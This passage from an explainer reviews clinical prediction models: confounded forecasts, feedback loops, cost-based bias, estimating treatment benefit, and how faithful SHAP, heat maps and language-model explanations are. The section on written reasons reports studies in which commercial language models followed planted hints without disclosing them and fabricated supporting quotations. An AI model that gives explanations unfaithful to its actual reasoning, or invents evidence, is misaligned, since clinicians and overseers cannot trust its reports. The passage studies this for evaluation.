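The researchers could have corrected the asthma error, for example by retraining the networks without asthma patients. But they worried mainly that the networks might contain similar errors nobody knew about. Pregnant women, for instance, might also get more aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could fix this by changing a single weight.

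Caruana and colleagues later found signs that the concern was justified. They trained a newer interpretable model on the 14,199 patients in one of the original datasets, and it predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The 1990s project had not noticed the last two patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier or more aggressive care.

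Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not expose the problem, because those patients received the same kind of care. A model that treats asthma as protective would score better on such a test. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls such a model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. Insurers want to know how patients will fare under usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know how that patient would fare without it.

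Repairing the model involves guesswork. Setting the asthma weight to zero implies that asthma makes no difference to risk, but Caruana and colleagues believe patients with asthma would be at much higher risk outside hospital. If nearly all of them went to intensive care, the data can't show how much higher that risk would be.

### Forecasts that make themselves come true

A forecast can also cause harm by changing who gets treated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Its model uses tumour growth rate to forecast six-month survival, and correctly predicts worse survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating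 the patients who benefit most.

Suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour (these numbers are also invented). When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing tumours are alive after six months. Under the new policy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours are still alive at six months, but only 20 with fast-growing tumours are. The model's c-statistic rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. If the centre monitored only the c-statistic, it would conclude that the model had improved, although 20 more patients had died.

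A calibration check would show that something had changed, because the model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But the usual remedy, retraining the model on recent patients, would make matters worse, because the new model would forecast 20% survival, which would seem to strengthen the case for withholding radiotherapy.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives another hypothetical example of the same cycle, involving ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood of patients whose lungs are failing. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model forecasts 9% for a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After retraining on several years of such cases, the model forecasts 0%.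 ECMO might meanwhile improve enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital would not find out because it does not offer them the treatment.

These examples show that such harm is possible but not how often it happens. But they do reflect a real practice. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. This may be good care if the treatment would be futile, but the scores can't establish that because they forecast how long patients will live, not how much treatment would extend their lives.

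### Good models that look wrong

Conversely, a forecast that leads to successful treatment can be counted as wrong. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model warns that a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and a steroid, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the warning counts as a false alarm.

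If 100 patients each have a 40% risk of low blood pressure without treatment, and treatment prevents half of the cases, only 20 patients will develop it. The model's forecast will then appear to be twice the true risk. The hospital might switch the model off, or recalibrate it so that similar patients get a forecast of 20%. If the alert threshold is 30%, those patients would no longer trigger an alert, and doctors might not treat them in time.

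Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this kind of effect could help explain results such as the poor performance of Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently.

A change in the c-statistic can therefore mean that patients are doing better or worse, depending on whose treatment changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a simple case with two risk groups, in which doctors used to treat everyone or no one and now use the model to treat only one group. If the change affects the high-risk group, a rising c-statistic means those patients are doing worse, and a falling one means they are doing better. If it affects the low-risk group, the reverse is true. Treatment decisions in real hospitals are rarely this simple, but hospitals still need to know who was treated before and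 after they introduced the model.

In the same simple case, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not improved anyone's outcome. Either doctors treat patients as they did before, or they have changed treatment only where the change makes no difference to the outcome. Stable calibration is reassuring for a model that only describes risk, but if the model is supposed to prevent the event, it is a reason to ask whether the model has any effect.

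To answer that question, both van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, like the one that tested CONCERN.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The choice of which outcome to predict can misdirect care even if treatment doesn't distort the data. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital examined, patients scoring in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration. The software prompted doctors to consider enrolling patients in the rest of the top 45%.

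Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients in the top 3% from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software forecast each patient's medical costs for the following year without using race, and its forecasts were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination in medical care. Care costs less for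 patients who have trouble getting it than for equally ill patients who don't, so an accurate cost forecast understated how much help Black patients needed.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained new models that differed only in the outcome they forecast. Black patients made up 14.1% of the 3% of patients with the highest forecasts when the outcome was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. That would matter to an insurer trying to save money, but much less to a clinic trying to find patients with poorly controlled disease.

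Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. Changing the outcome the algorithm predicted was more effective at reducing the bias. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the problem in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that combined cost with illness, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

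Even a perfect forecast of illness would not identify the patients the programme could help most. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that identifying them requires estimating each patient's treatment effect, and that health systems avoid this problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

### Models that recommend treatments

One possible response to this problem is to forecast treatments instead of risks. Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, trained models to forecast which of ten treatments, such as antibiotics or a blood transfusion, a deteriorating patient needed. They compared logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and a combination of all three. The average c-statistic ranged from 0.66 for anticoagulants to 0.87 for drugs that correct the heart's rhythm.

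A model trained on ordinary hospital records would learn only which treatments clinicians usually give. If they often gave a useless drug, the model would recommend it. To avoid this, Pulick and colleagues had trained reviewers read the records of 2,480 patients who had deteriorated and decide which treatments were lifesaving. The reviewers could include a treatment even if the patient had died before receiving it.

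These judgements are a better guide than the treatments alone, but they are not measured treatment effects. The reviewers could see how patients responded to treatment but not what would have happened without it, so they might credit antibiotics for helping a patient who would have recovered anyway. The judgements were also close to usual practice. In the test hospital, 295 of the 300 patients whom reviewers considered to need antibiotics or similar drugs had received them.

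The models may also have picked up signs of treatment that had already begun. For anticoagulants, the average c-statistic fell from 0.66 to 0.59 among patients who had not received one in the previous 48 hours. Pulick and colleagues think this is partly because heparin, a common anticoagulant, changes the result of a clotting test that the models used. A high score could then mean that a doctor had already started the drug, which would not help a doctor decide whether to start it.

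Pulick and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the recommendations improve outcomes. Their models might still be useful as reminders, since many patients had not yet received the treatment when their risk score first rose. But a high score for steroids, for example, means that the patient resembles others whom reviewers thought steroids had saved. To find out whether steroids help, researchers would have to compare similar patients who did and did not receive them.

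### Estimating who will benefit

Nobody can observe a treatment's effect on an individual patient, because the patient either gets the treatment or doesn't. Inoue (2025), in *The High-benefit Approach*, explains that researchers can estimate the average effect among patients who share characteristics such as age, sex and blood pressure. A randomised trial is the best source of data because treatment is assigned at random rather than by a doctor's judgement. If 10% of untreated patients and 6% of treated patients in one subgroup have the event the treatment is meant to prevent, the estimated benefit for that subgroup is 4 percentage points.

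A causal forest can search for such subgroups by combining thousands of decision trees. Each tree separates patients by how much the treatment changes their outcome, rather than by how high their risk is. In one tree from Inoue's invented example, a treatment reduces harmful events by 3 percentage points in women over 65 but may increase them by 2 points in men with lower blood pressure.

Researchers can also use causal models on ordinary hospital records, but only under strong assumptions. The records must include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If surgeons avoided operating on frail patients and nobody recorded frailty, surgery would look more effective than it is. Each kind of patient must also have had some chance of getting each option, which was probably not true of asthma patients in the pneumonia data. Finally, the treatment in the records must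 be the same as the one the doctor is now considering. Randomisation satisfies the first assumption. With ordinary records, researchers can make it more plausible by measuring more of the factors that affect treatment and outcome, but they can't prove it.

Inoue compares two ways of choosing whom to treat, based on SPRINT, a large randomised trial of intensive blood pressure treatment. Treating people with a systolic pressure of 130 or more reduced cardiovascular events by an estimated 1.65 percentage points, while treating everyone predicted to benefit by a causal forest reduced them by 9.36 points. The second figure is hard to believe. The trial found a 25% reduction in risk overall, and if that amounted to about 1.65 points, the average person's risk without intensive treatment was only about 6.6%, which is less than the claimed reduction. Choosing people by expected benefit may well work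 better than choosing them by blood pressure, but probably not by that much.

Estimates of how much an individual will benefit can also depend heavily on the method. *Comparison of causal forest and regression-based approaches to evaluate treatment effect heterogeneity* applies both methods to data on two types of diabetes drug. Both found that some patients did better on one type than on the other, but they gave markedly different estimates for individual patients. The regression, the simpler method, was substantially better at finding groups with a clinically important benefit. Choosing a treatment also requires estimating its harms. *Benefit and harm of intensive blood pressure treatment* presents models, developed with data from SPRINT and another trial, that estimate both how much intensive treatment lowers a patient's cardiovascular risk and how much it raises the risk of serious side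 effects.

In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) tested ranking patients by expected benefit in a working programme similar to the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied. The programme offered help from pharmacists, therapists and community health workers to 9,266 people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Some clinics ranked patients by their risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay, using gradient-boosted trees. Others switched to a causal forest that estimated how much the programme would reduce that risk. Only 20.4% of the patients in the top third of one ranking were also in the top third of the other. People with newer diagnoses, fewer illnesses and more trouble getting or taking their medicines tended to rank higher by benefit.

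After the switch, clinics that ranked patients by benefit had 92 fewer visits per 1,000 patients per month than expected, a fall of about half. That is surprisingly large for a change in the order in which staff contacted patients, especially since only 31% of patients took part in the programme. Participants had 208 fewer visits per 1,000 per month, which accounts for only about 64 of the 92. The rest would have to come from people who never took part, so chance or other differences between the clinics probably explain some of the fall. The clinics were not randomly assigned, and all but one of the researchers work for the company that runs the programme. A trial that randomly assigned clinics to one ranking or the other would be much more reliable.

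## What do explanations of a forecast show, and are they true to the model?

Clinicians who doubt a forecast usually want to know why the model gave it, so many systems show an explanation. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a doctor and faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and it can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a network forecasts death from chest X-rays partly by recognising images from the portable scanner that staff take to patients who are too ill to move. An explanation that highlighted only the lungs would look convincing but be unfaithful. A faithful explanation might highlight the scanner's label in the corner of the image, which would look absurd to a doctor but reveal the fault.

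### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

Feature attribution divides a forecast among the patient's data items. The best-known method for hospital records, SHAP, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a game among cooperating players. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's forecast and a baseline, such as the average forecast for a reference group.

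Suppose a model uses a patient's age and blood lactate to forecast their risk of dying in hospital. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Inputs taken from this patient | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Lactate only | 22% |
| Age only | 16% |
| Both | 40% |

Lactate alone raises the forecast from 10% to 22%, or 12 points, and age alone raises it to 16%, or 6 points. Together they raise it to 40%, or 30 points, because in this model high lactate raises the risk more in older people. The credit for lactate therefore depends on whether it is added before or after age. It gets 12 points if it is added first and 24 if it is added second, when the forecast rises from 16% to 40%. SHAP takes the average, 18. Age gets 6 points if it is added first and 18 if it is added second, for an average of 12. The two averages add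 up to the 30-point rise.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, give the general formula as

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where φᵢ is the number of points for input i, d is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the forecast when only those inputs come from the patient. The second bracket is the change from adding input i. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For lactate, S is either empty or contains only age, and each case has a weight of ½, so the formula gives ½ × (22 − 10) + ½ × (40 − 16) = 18.

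Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions. The points add up to the difference between the forecast and the baseline. Two inputs that always make the same difference get the same points, and an input that never makes a difference gets none. If a hospital averaged the forecasts of two models, each input's points would be the average of its points in the two models.

The clinician sees only a bar for each input, such as lactate +18 and age +12, and not the arithmetic behind it. The software may not have done the full calculation, because each extra input doubles the number of combinations. Twenty inputs have more than a million, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible with more than 20 inputs. A shortcut gives exact values for tree models such as gradient boosting, but for neural networks the software has to approximate, for example by trying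 a random sample of combinations.

The points also depend on the baseline. A model needs a value for every input, so when SHAP leaves an input out, it has to fill in a value, usually one taken from reference patients. In the example, the reference patients were younger and had normal lactate. The points would be different with other reference patients.

| Reference patients | Baseline risk | Points for lactate | Points for age | Forecast |
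|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, normal lactate | 10% | 18 | 12 | 40% |
| Same age as the patient, normal lactate | 16% | 24 | 0 | 40% |
| Younger, same lactate as the patient | 22% | 0 | 18 | 40% |

All three rows are correct, but they suit different questions. A geriatrician who wants to know why this patient is at higher risk than other people of the same age needs the second row, where age gets no points even though it contributes to the 40%. Interpreting a SHAP chart properly requires knowing the reference group.

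Correlated inputs cause another problem. Upper and lower blood pressure readings, for example, tend to rise and fall together. If SHAP combines the patient's upper reading with a reference patient's lower one, the lower reading can be higher than the upper. The model was never trained on such a combination, so its forecast is meaningless, but SHAP still includes it in the average.

Some versions of SHAP avoid impossible patients by averaging the forecasts for real patients who share the known value, but they can give credit to an input that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model uses only lactate and forecasts 40% for a patient, compared with an average of 10%. The average forecast for people of the patient's age is 16%, because older people in this hospital tend to have higher lactate. The version of SHAP that allows impossible patients gives lactate all 30 percentage points of the difference.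 The version that avoids them gives lactate 27 points and age 3, although changing the patient's age would never change the forecast. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that the two versions can differ by any factor when inputs are perfectly correlated. They recommend the version that allows impossible patients as the default for tabular data, with the other as a supplement when the correlation is meaningful.

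### Reading the points as causes

If the patient's lactate returns to the reference level and age stays the same, the model's forecast falls from 40% to 16%, a drop of 24 percentage points. A doctor who sees "lactate +18" could easily conclude that bringing lactate down to normal would cut the risk by 18 points, which is wrong even as a statement about the model.

The points also don't show what is causing the patient's risk or what treatment would achieve, because SHAP only divides the model's predicted risk among its inputs. For example, high lactate is often a sign of poor circulation, and a treatment that lowered the lactate reading without restoring the circulation might not help. Sarpong and Commey found causal claims in published papers, including that an input "caused" a prediction, and they warn that no standard attribution method supports such claims without strong extra assumptions.

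Similarly, if a pneumonia network had learned the asthma pattern described earlier, a faithful attribution would show asthma lowering the forecast risk of death. The attribution would describe the model correctly, even though asthma itself does not lower that risk.

### When attributions disagree

LIME, another widely used attribution method, makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's record and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, prioritizing the copies most similar to the original record, and reports the formula's weights as the explanation. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that the explanation for the same patient can change with the set of copies used. LIME's weights also don't add up to the difference between the forecast and a baseline, which makes it hard to check whether anything is missing from the explanation.

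*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how stable SHAP and LIME explanations are when developers group numerical inputs into bands, as they might with age. Across 120 cases, explanations sometimes changed substantially when the forecast did not. In one test, about 5% of SHAP's total attribution shifted, enough to reorder the middle of the ranking of inputs. With finer bands, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between repeated runs of LIME. The top inputs never moved, which is some reason to trust the first two or three items on a chart more than the order of the rest.

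Different explanation methods disagree more with each other. In an earlier study that Sarpong and Commey describe, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. The median correlation between two methods' rankings of the same inputs was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Bilodeau and colleagues later proved that no attribution method can satisfy even a short list of reasonable requirements, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

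Sarpong and Commey argue that much of this disagreement comes from methods using different baselines or different definitions of a missing input, not from error. They count two methods as truly disagreeing only if the methods share these choices and still differ by more than approximation can explain. This rule is sensible for researchers, but a clinician usually sees one chart from one method and cannot tell whether another would have ranked a different input first. Researchers have also manipulated attributions, changing them drastically while leaving the forecasts almost the same.

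### Heat maps

An X-ray or ECG has too many inputs for a bar chart, so the software shows the attribution as colours over the image or tracing. The simplest heat maps colour each pixel by its gradient, which is how much the network's output would change if that pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods, uses gradients at a later layer, where units respond to larger shapes, and produces a smooth patch of colour over a region. Other methods, designed for transformers, use attention weights.

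A gradient can be small even for an input that strongly affects the output. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model whose output is 1 − e^(−5x). Suppose x is the height of a wave on an ECG, on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.993, so the wave accounts for almost the entire result. But the curve has levelled off by the time x reaches 1, where its slope is only 0.034, so a gradient map would show the wave as nearly irrelevant. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by adding up the slopes between a baseline and the actual value, but its result depends on the choice of baseline, as SHAP's does.

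Even a faithful heat map shows only which parts of an ECG influenced the forecast, not what the network detected there. Colour over the P wave could mean that the wave was too wide or too flat, or that its normal shape lowered the risk.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether heat maps are faithful to the model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and drew the maps again. This erases what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change a great deal. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, while Guided BackProp and Guided Grad-CAM failed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a companion test in which many methods produced sensible-looking maps for networks that were trained on random labels and did no better than guessing.

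In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided BackProp passed a version of the scrambling test that used images containing several objects. The paper concludes that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

Results in 2026 are still mixed. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that one method's maps barely changed (rank correlation of about 1.00) when the researchers scrambled the last three layers of an image network. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), another method's maps had a correlation of only 0.28 with the originals after the researchers scrambled all the weights.

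Whether a heat map passes this test can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tested a network for medical images, one type of map scored 0.96 out of 1 for overall similarity after the network's weights were scrambled, which suggests failure, but the most highlighted tenth of the map overlapped with the original's by only 11%, about what chance would produce. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that similarity scores can stay misleadingly high because some of the image's structure survives the scrambling. A developer who reports that a heat map passed should therefore say how they measured similarity. Passing is a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still highlight the wrong region.

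### Erasing what the map highlights

In a more demanding test, researchers erase the highlighted parts of the image, starting with the brightest, and record how quickly the network's confidence falls. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall much faster than when they erase parts at random.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, used this test to compare seven heat-map methods on a transformer that classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They erased patches of the scan in several ways, including painting them black and leaving them out of the transformer's calculation. The scores below are the transformer's average confidence as patches are erased, so lower is better.

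| Order of removal | Patches painted black | Patches left out |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |

When researchers black out patches of a scan, even the best maps barely beat random removal, probably because a scan with black squares is so unlike the training images that the network's confidence collapses no matter where the squares are. Leaving the patches out instead avoids this problem and shows clear differences between the methods. The same map can look useless or fairly faithful depending on how researchers remove the patches.

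A radiologist could not have picked out the more faithful methods by looking at the maps. Most methods highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, but their faithfulness scores differed substantially. In scans without a lesion, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout scored about the same, though their maps looked clearly different. The network was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking of methods may not hold for more accurate networks. Even so, the mismatch between appearance and faithfulness is a good reason not to judge a heat map by eye.

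ECG maps have a similar problem. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) applied 13 explanation methods to four accurate networks, each detecting a different heart condition. Several methods consistently highlighted the tallest waves, whichever condition the network detected. One of the conditions was atrioventricular block, which cardiologists diagnose from the length of the PR interval, a mostly flat stretch before the tall waves. The same pattern across different conditions suggests that these methods highlight high voltages whether or not the network relies on them, although the networks might have been using the tall waves in a way that cardiologists don't.

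That comparison was possible because guidelines specify where cardiologists should look for each condition. No such guideline exists for checking a network that forecasts death within a year. The *ECG-surv* maps described earlier highlighted the region around the P wave. The P wave is small, so a preference for tall waves can't explain the maps, but they could still be unfaithful to the model for other reasons.

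### Similar patients and "what if" statements

Some systems explain a forecast by showing similar patients from the past and what happened to them. The network converts each patient's data into a list of numbers before it produces a forecast, and the software finds earlier patients whose lists are closest to the current patient's. Doctors are used to reasoning from past cases, so this can feel natural. But the software doesn't show what made the patients similar to the network. A doctor may notice that they all had heart failure, while the network may have matched them because they were all on the same ward.

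A handful of cases can also misrepresent the risk. If a patient's risk is 20%, as forecast, and the system shows five patients with the same risk, there is about a one in three chance that none of the five had the event (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The doctor might then dismiss a correct forecast.

A counterfactual statement describes a change to the patient's data that would change the forecast. *UniCoMTE* (2025) presents a method for searching for changes to an abnormal ECG that would make a network classify it as normal. Counterfactuals are easy to check, because anyone with access to the model can make the change and run the model again. If the forecast changes as stated, the statement is faithful to the model about that change.

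A valid counterfactual may still be an odd or incomplete account of the forecast. In the lactate example, suppose the software raises an alert at 25%. Changing the lactate value to normal would lower the forecast to 16%, and making the patient younger would lower it to 22%. Both are valid counterfactuals because either change would cancel the alert, but the software may show only one of them, and nobody can change a patient's age.

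Counterfactuals also encourage doctors to treat a model's output as medical advice. Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, showed ten clinicians several kinds of explanation for heart disease models, including the counterfactual that reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%. The clinicians rated such statements 4.2 out of 5 on average for usefulness, and one commented, "I can tell the patient what to change."

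But the statement describes how the model's forecast changes when someone enters a lower cholesterol value and leaves everything else the same. The model learned from people who already had different cholesterol levels, and these people may also have differed in diet, income, other illnesses and medication. Lowering one person's cholesterol with a drug doesn't change those other factors. Trials provide strong evidence that lowering cholesterol prevents heart attacks, so the advice is reasonable, but the estimate of the benefit should come from those trials. The 15% is also ambiguous, since cutting a 40% risk by 15% could mean a relative cut, to 34%, or a cut of 15 percentage points, to 25%.

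For other inputs, even the direction could be wrong. People who take heart failure drugs have a higher risk of death than people who don't, because they have heart failure. A model could learn this association and produce a counterfactual in which stopping the drug lowers the forecast risk. The counterfactual would be faithful to the model, but a patient who stopped the drug because of it could die.

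### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can give a forecast and then explain it in ordinary sentences. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used one to forecast type 2 diabetes from doctors' notes, with a smaller language model checking its reasoning. They also built a graph neural network for the same task, which was more accurate but did not provide written reasoning.

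Written explanations are the easiest kind to read, but their fluency makes it hard to judge whether they are accurate. A language model produces an explanation as it does any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that nothing in this process guarantees that the stated reason is the real one. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that irrelevant features of a prompt could influence a model's answer without being mentioned in its explanation.

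Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 medical exam questions. In one experiment, they added a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the models chose that answer 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of cases. These omissions are strong evidence of unfaithfulness, because the hint clearly changed the answers. In a hospital, a referral letter with a mistaken diagnosis could act as a similar hint, and the model's explanation might list only the patient's symptoms. In another experiment, the correct answer to every example question was option B. This pattern barely affected the models' answers, although earlier models had been vulnerable to similar cues.

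Afolabi and colleagues also had the models quote the part of the question behind each step of their reasoning. When the researchers blanked out one quotation at a time, the answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six models and 150 questions. They removed the clinical concepts the models had cited, one at a time, and the answer changed in 23.3% of cases.

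These low percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because questions with several clues should produce low percentages even if the explanations are true to the model. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from a fever, a cough, crackling sounds in the chest and a shadow on the X-ray would make the same diagnosis without knowing about the cough, but the cough could still have been one of the reasons. This could also explain why Bolla and colleagues found that removing a concept changed correct answers less often (21%) than incorrect ones (40%). They interpret this as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and produce the justifications afterwards, but the correct answers may have had more evidence behind them.

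In one comparison, pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited. A clinician who consults a second model may therefore get the same answer with almost entirely different reasons.

Language models can also invent their evidence. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), two models made predictions about clinical trials from 250 trial protocols and quoted passages in support. Between 16% and 19% of the quotations did not appear in the protocol. The rate might be higher or lower with patient records, but software can easily check whether a quotation appears in its source, and hospitals should insist on this check.

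*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of models' written explanations. The researchers reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. They had 18 language models make predictions about people described in short profiles, including whether a patient had heart disease or would have a recurrence of breast cancer. Other models then guessed each model's answer for a similar person, with and without seeing its explanation of the original prediction. Seeing the explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the wrong guesses. These explanations also helped more than those written by other, sometimes stronger, models that had given the same answer. They therefore seem to contain some information about how a model reached its answer.

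But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every observer guessed wrong. The rate was generally lower for the larger models, at around 6% to 9%, than for the smallest ones, but clinicians can't tell which explanations are misleading. Newer models have come out since these studies, so the percentages may be out of date. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review from October, still calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers test medical language models. For now, a written reason is most useful as a list of things to check in the patient's record.

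### Models that need no separate explanation

An interpretable model, such as a short logistic regression, avoids the question of faithfulness, because the clinician looks at the model's own calculation. Additive models are more flexible, since they replace each fixed weight with a curve. An additive model of the lactate example would compute

z = b + f₁(age) + f₂(lactate) + f₁₂(age, lactate),

and convert z to a probability with the same formula as a logistic regression. Here b is a constant, f₁ and f₂ are curves that the model learns from data, and f₁₂ is an extra amount for particular combinations of the two inputs. The clinician can look at a graph of each curve and see, for example, that risk rises steeply above a certain lactate level. Without f₁₂, a model that matched the first three forecasts in the example would give about 33% to a patient with both risk factors, not 40%.

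The curves are faithful to the model but, like SHAP, they don't show causes. Caruana and colleagues' interpretable model still treated asthma as protective. If two inputs are closely correlated, the model can also split their effect between the two curves almost arbitrarily, so neither curve makes much sense alone.

How much less accurate an interpretable model is depends on the data. In the 1990s pneumonia project, neural networks were much more accurate than logistic regression. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (Yan, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gap in forecasts of falls and related injuries among 245,614 Scottish patients over 50. A standard Cox model, a type of regression for time to an event, had a c-statistic of 0.805, while a random survival forest, which combines many decision trees, had 0.820. The researchers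 then used SHAP to find patterns in the forest and added them to the Cox model, which raised its c-statistic to 0.815.

On this evidence, an interpretable model can perform almost as well as a complex one on tabular data. But the improved Cox model had 221 terms for pairs of inputs, so although its calculation can be inspected, no doctor could follow it during an appointment. The original Cox model, with 58 inputs and no pairs, was easier to follow and only 0.015 behind the forest.

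In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes and revises a short program of readable rules that check, for example, whether the patient is at least 65 and has an upper blood pressure reading below 90. The finished program makes the forecasts without the language model. Xu and colleagues report that its accuracy was comparable to that of the best existing methods on data from UK Biobank and intensive care units, and that its advantages were clearest when there were few patients or the outcome was rare.

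Neural networks for tables are improving too. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) describes TabPFN, a family of networks that learn general patterns from many datasets before they are applied to a hospital's own data. The second version outperformed all earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 records, and the third can handle a million. Yan and colleagues compared their model with a forest, not with one of these networks, so the loss in performance from using an interpretable model could be larger than their results suggest. The loss may be larger still compared with models that use a patient's whole history, such as Curiosity, which beat the best model built specifically to forecast readmission.

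Interpretable models are harder to apply to images and ECGs because a single pixel or voltage means nothing by itself. Developers can first measure named features, such as the heart rate or the length of an interval, and use those as inputs. But the model can't use information the measurements miss, and part of the accuracy of the ECG networks described earlier came from such information.

*ECG-IMN* (2026) presents a network that aims to be interpretable while still using the full recording. It produces a simple formula for each ECG, whose weights show how much each part of the tracing raised or lowered the probability of a heart attack. The weights are faithful because the model uses them to calculate the result. But they come from a neural network as opaque as any other, so a cardiologist can see that one stretch of the tracing counted heavily but not why.

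Changing the model also changes the forecast. In an example from the paper, a network explained with Grad-CAM estimated a 56% probability of a heart attack from one recording, while two interpretable versions estimated 95% and 74%. One recording can't show which model is most accurate, but a hospital that switches to an interpretable model has to validate the forecasts again.

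## How much interpretability do clinicians need?

A doctor surprised by a high-risk forecast might ask whether the model usually works for patients like this one, or why it rated this patient's risk so high. Past results can show whether the model works, even if nobody understands its calculation, but not why it gave a particular forecast. People often use "interpretability" to cover both questions and several others, so it helps to separate them.

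| Information | What a clinician can do with it | Decisions that need it most |
|---|---|---|
| How the model performed on similar patients | Judge how often a flag is right | All of them, starting with whether to use the model |
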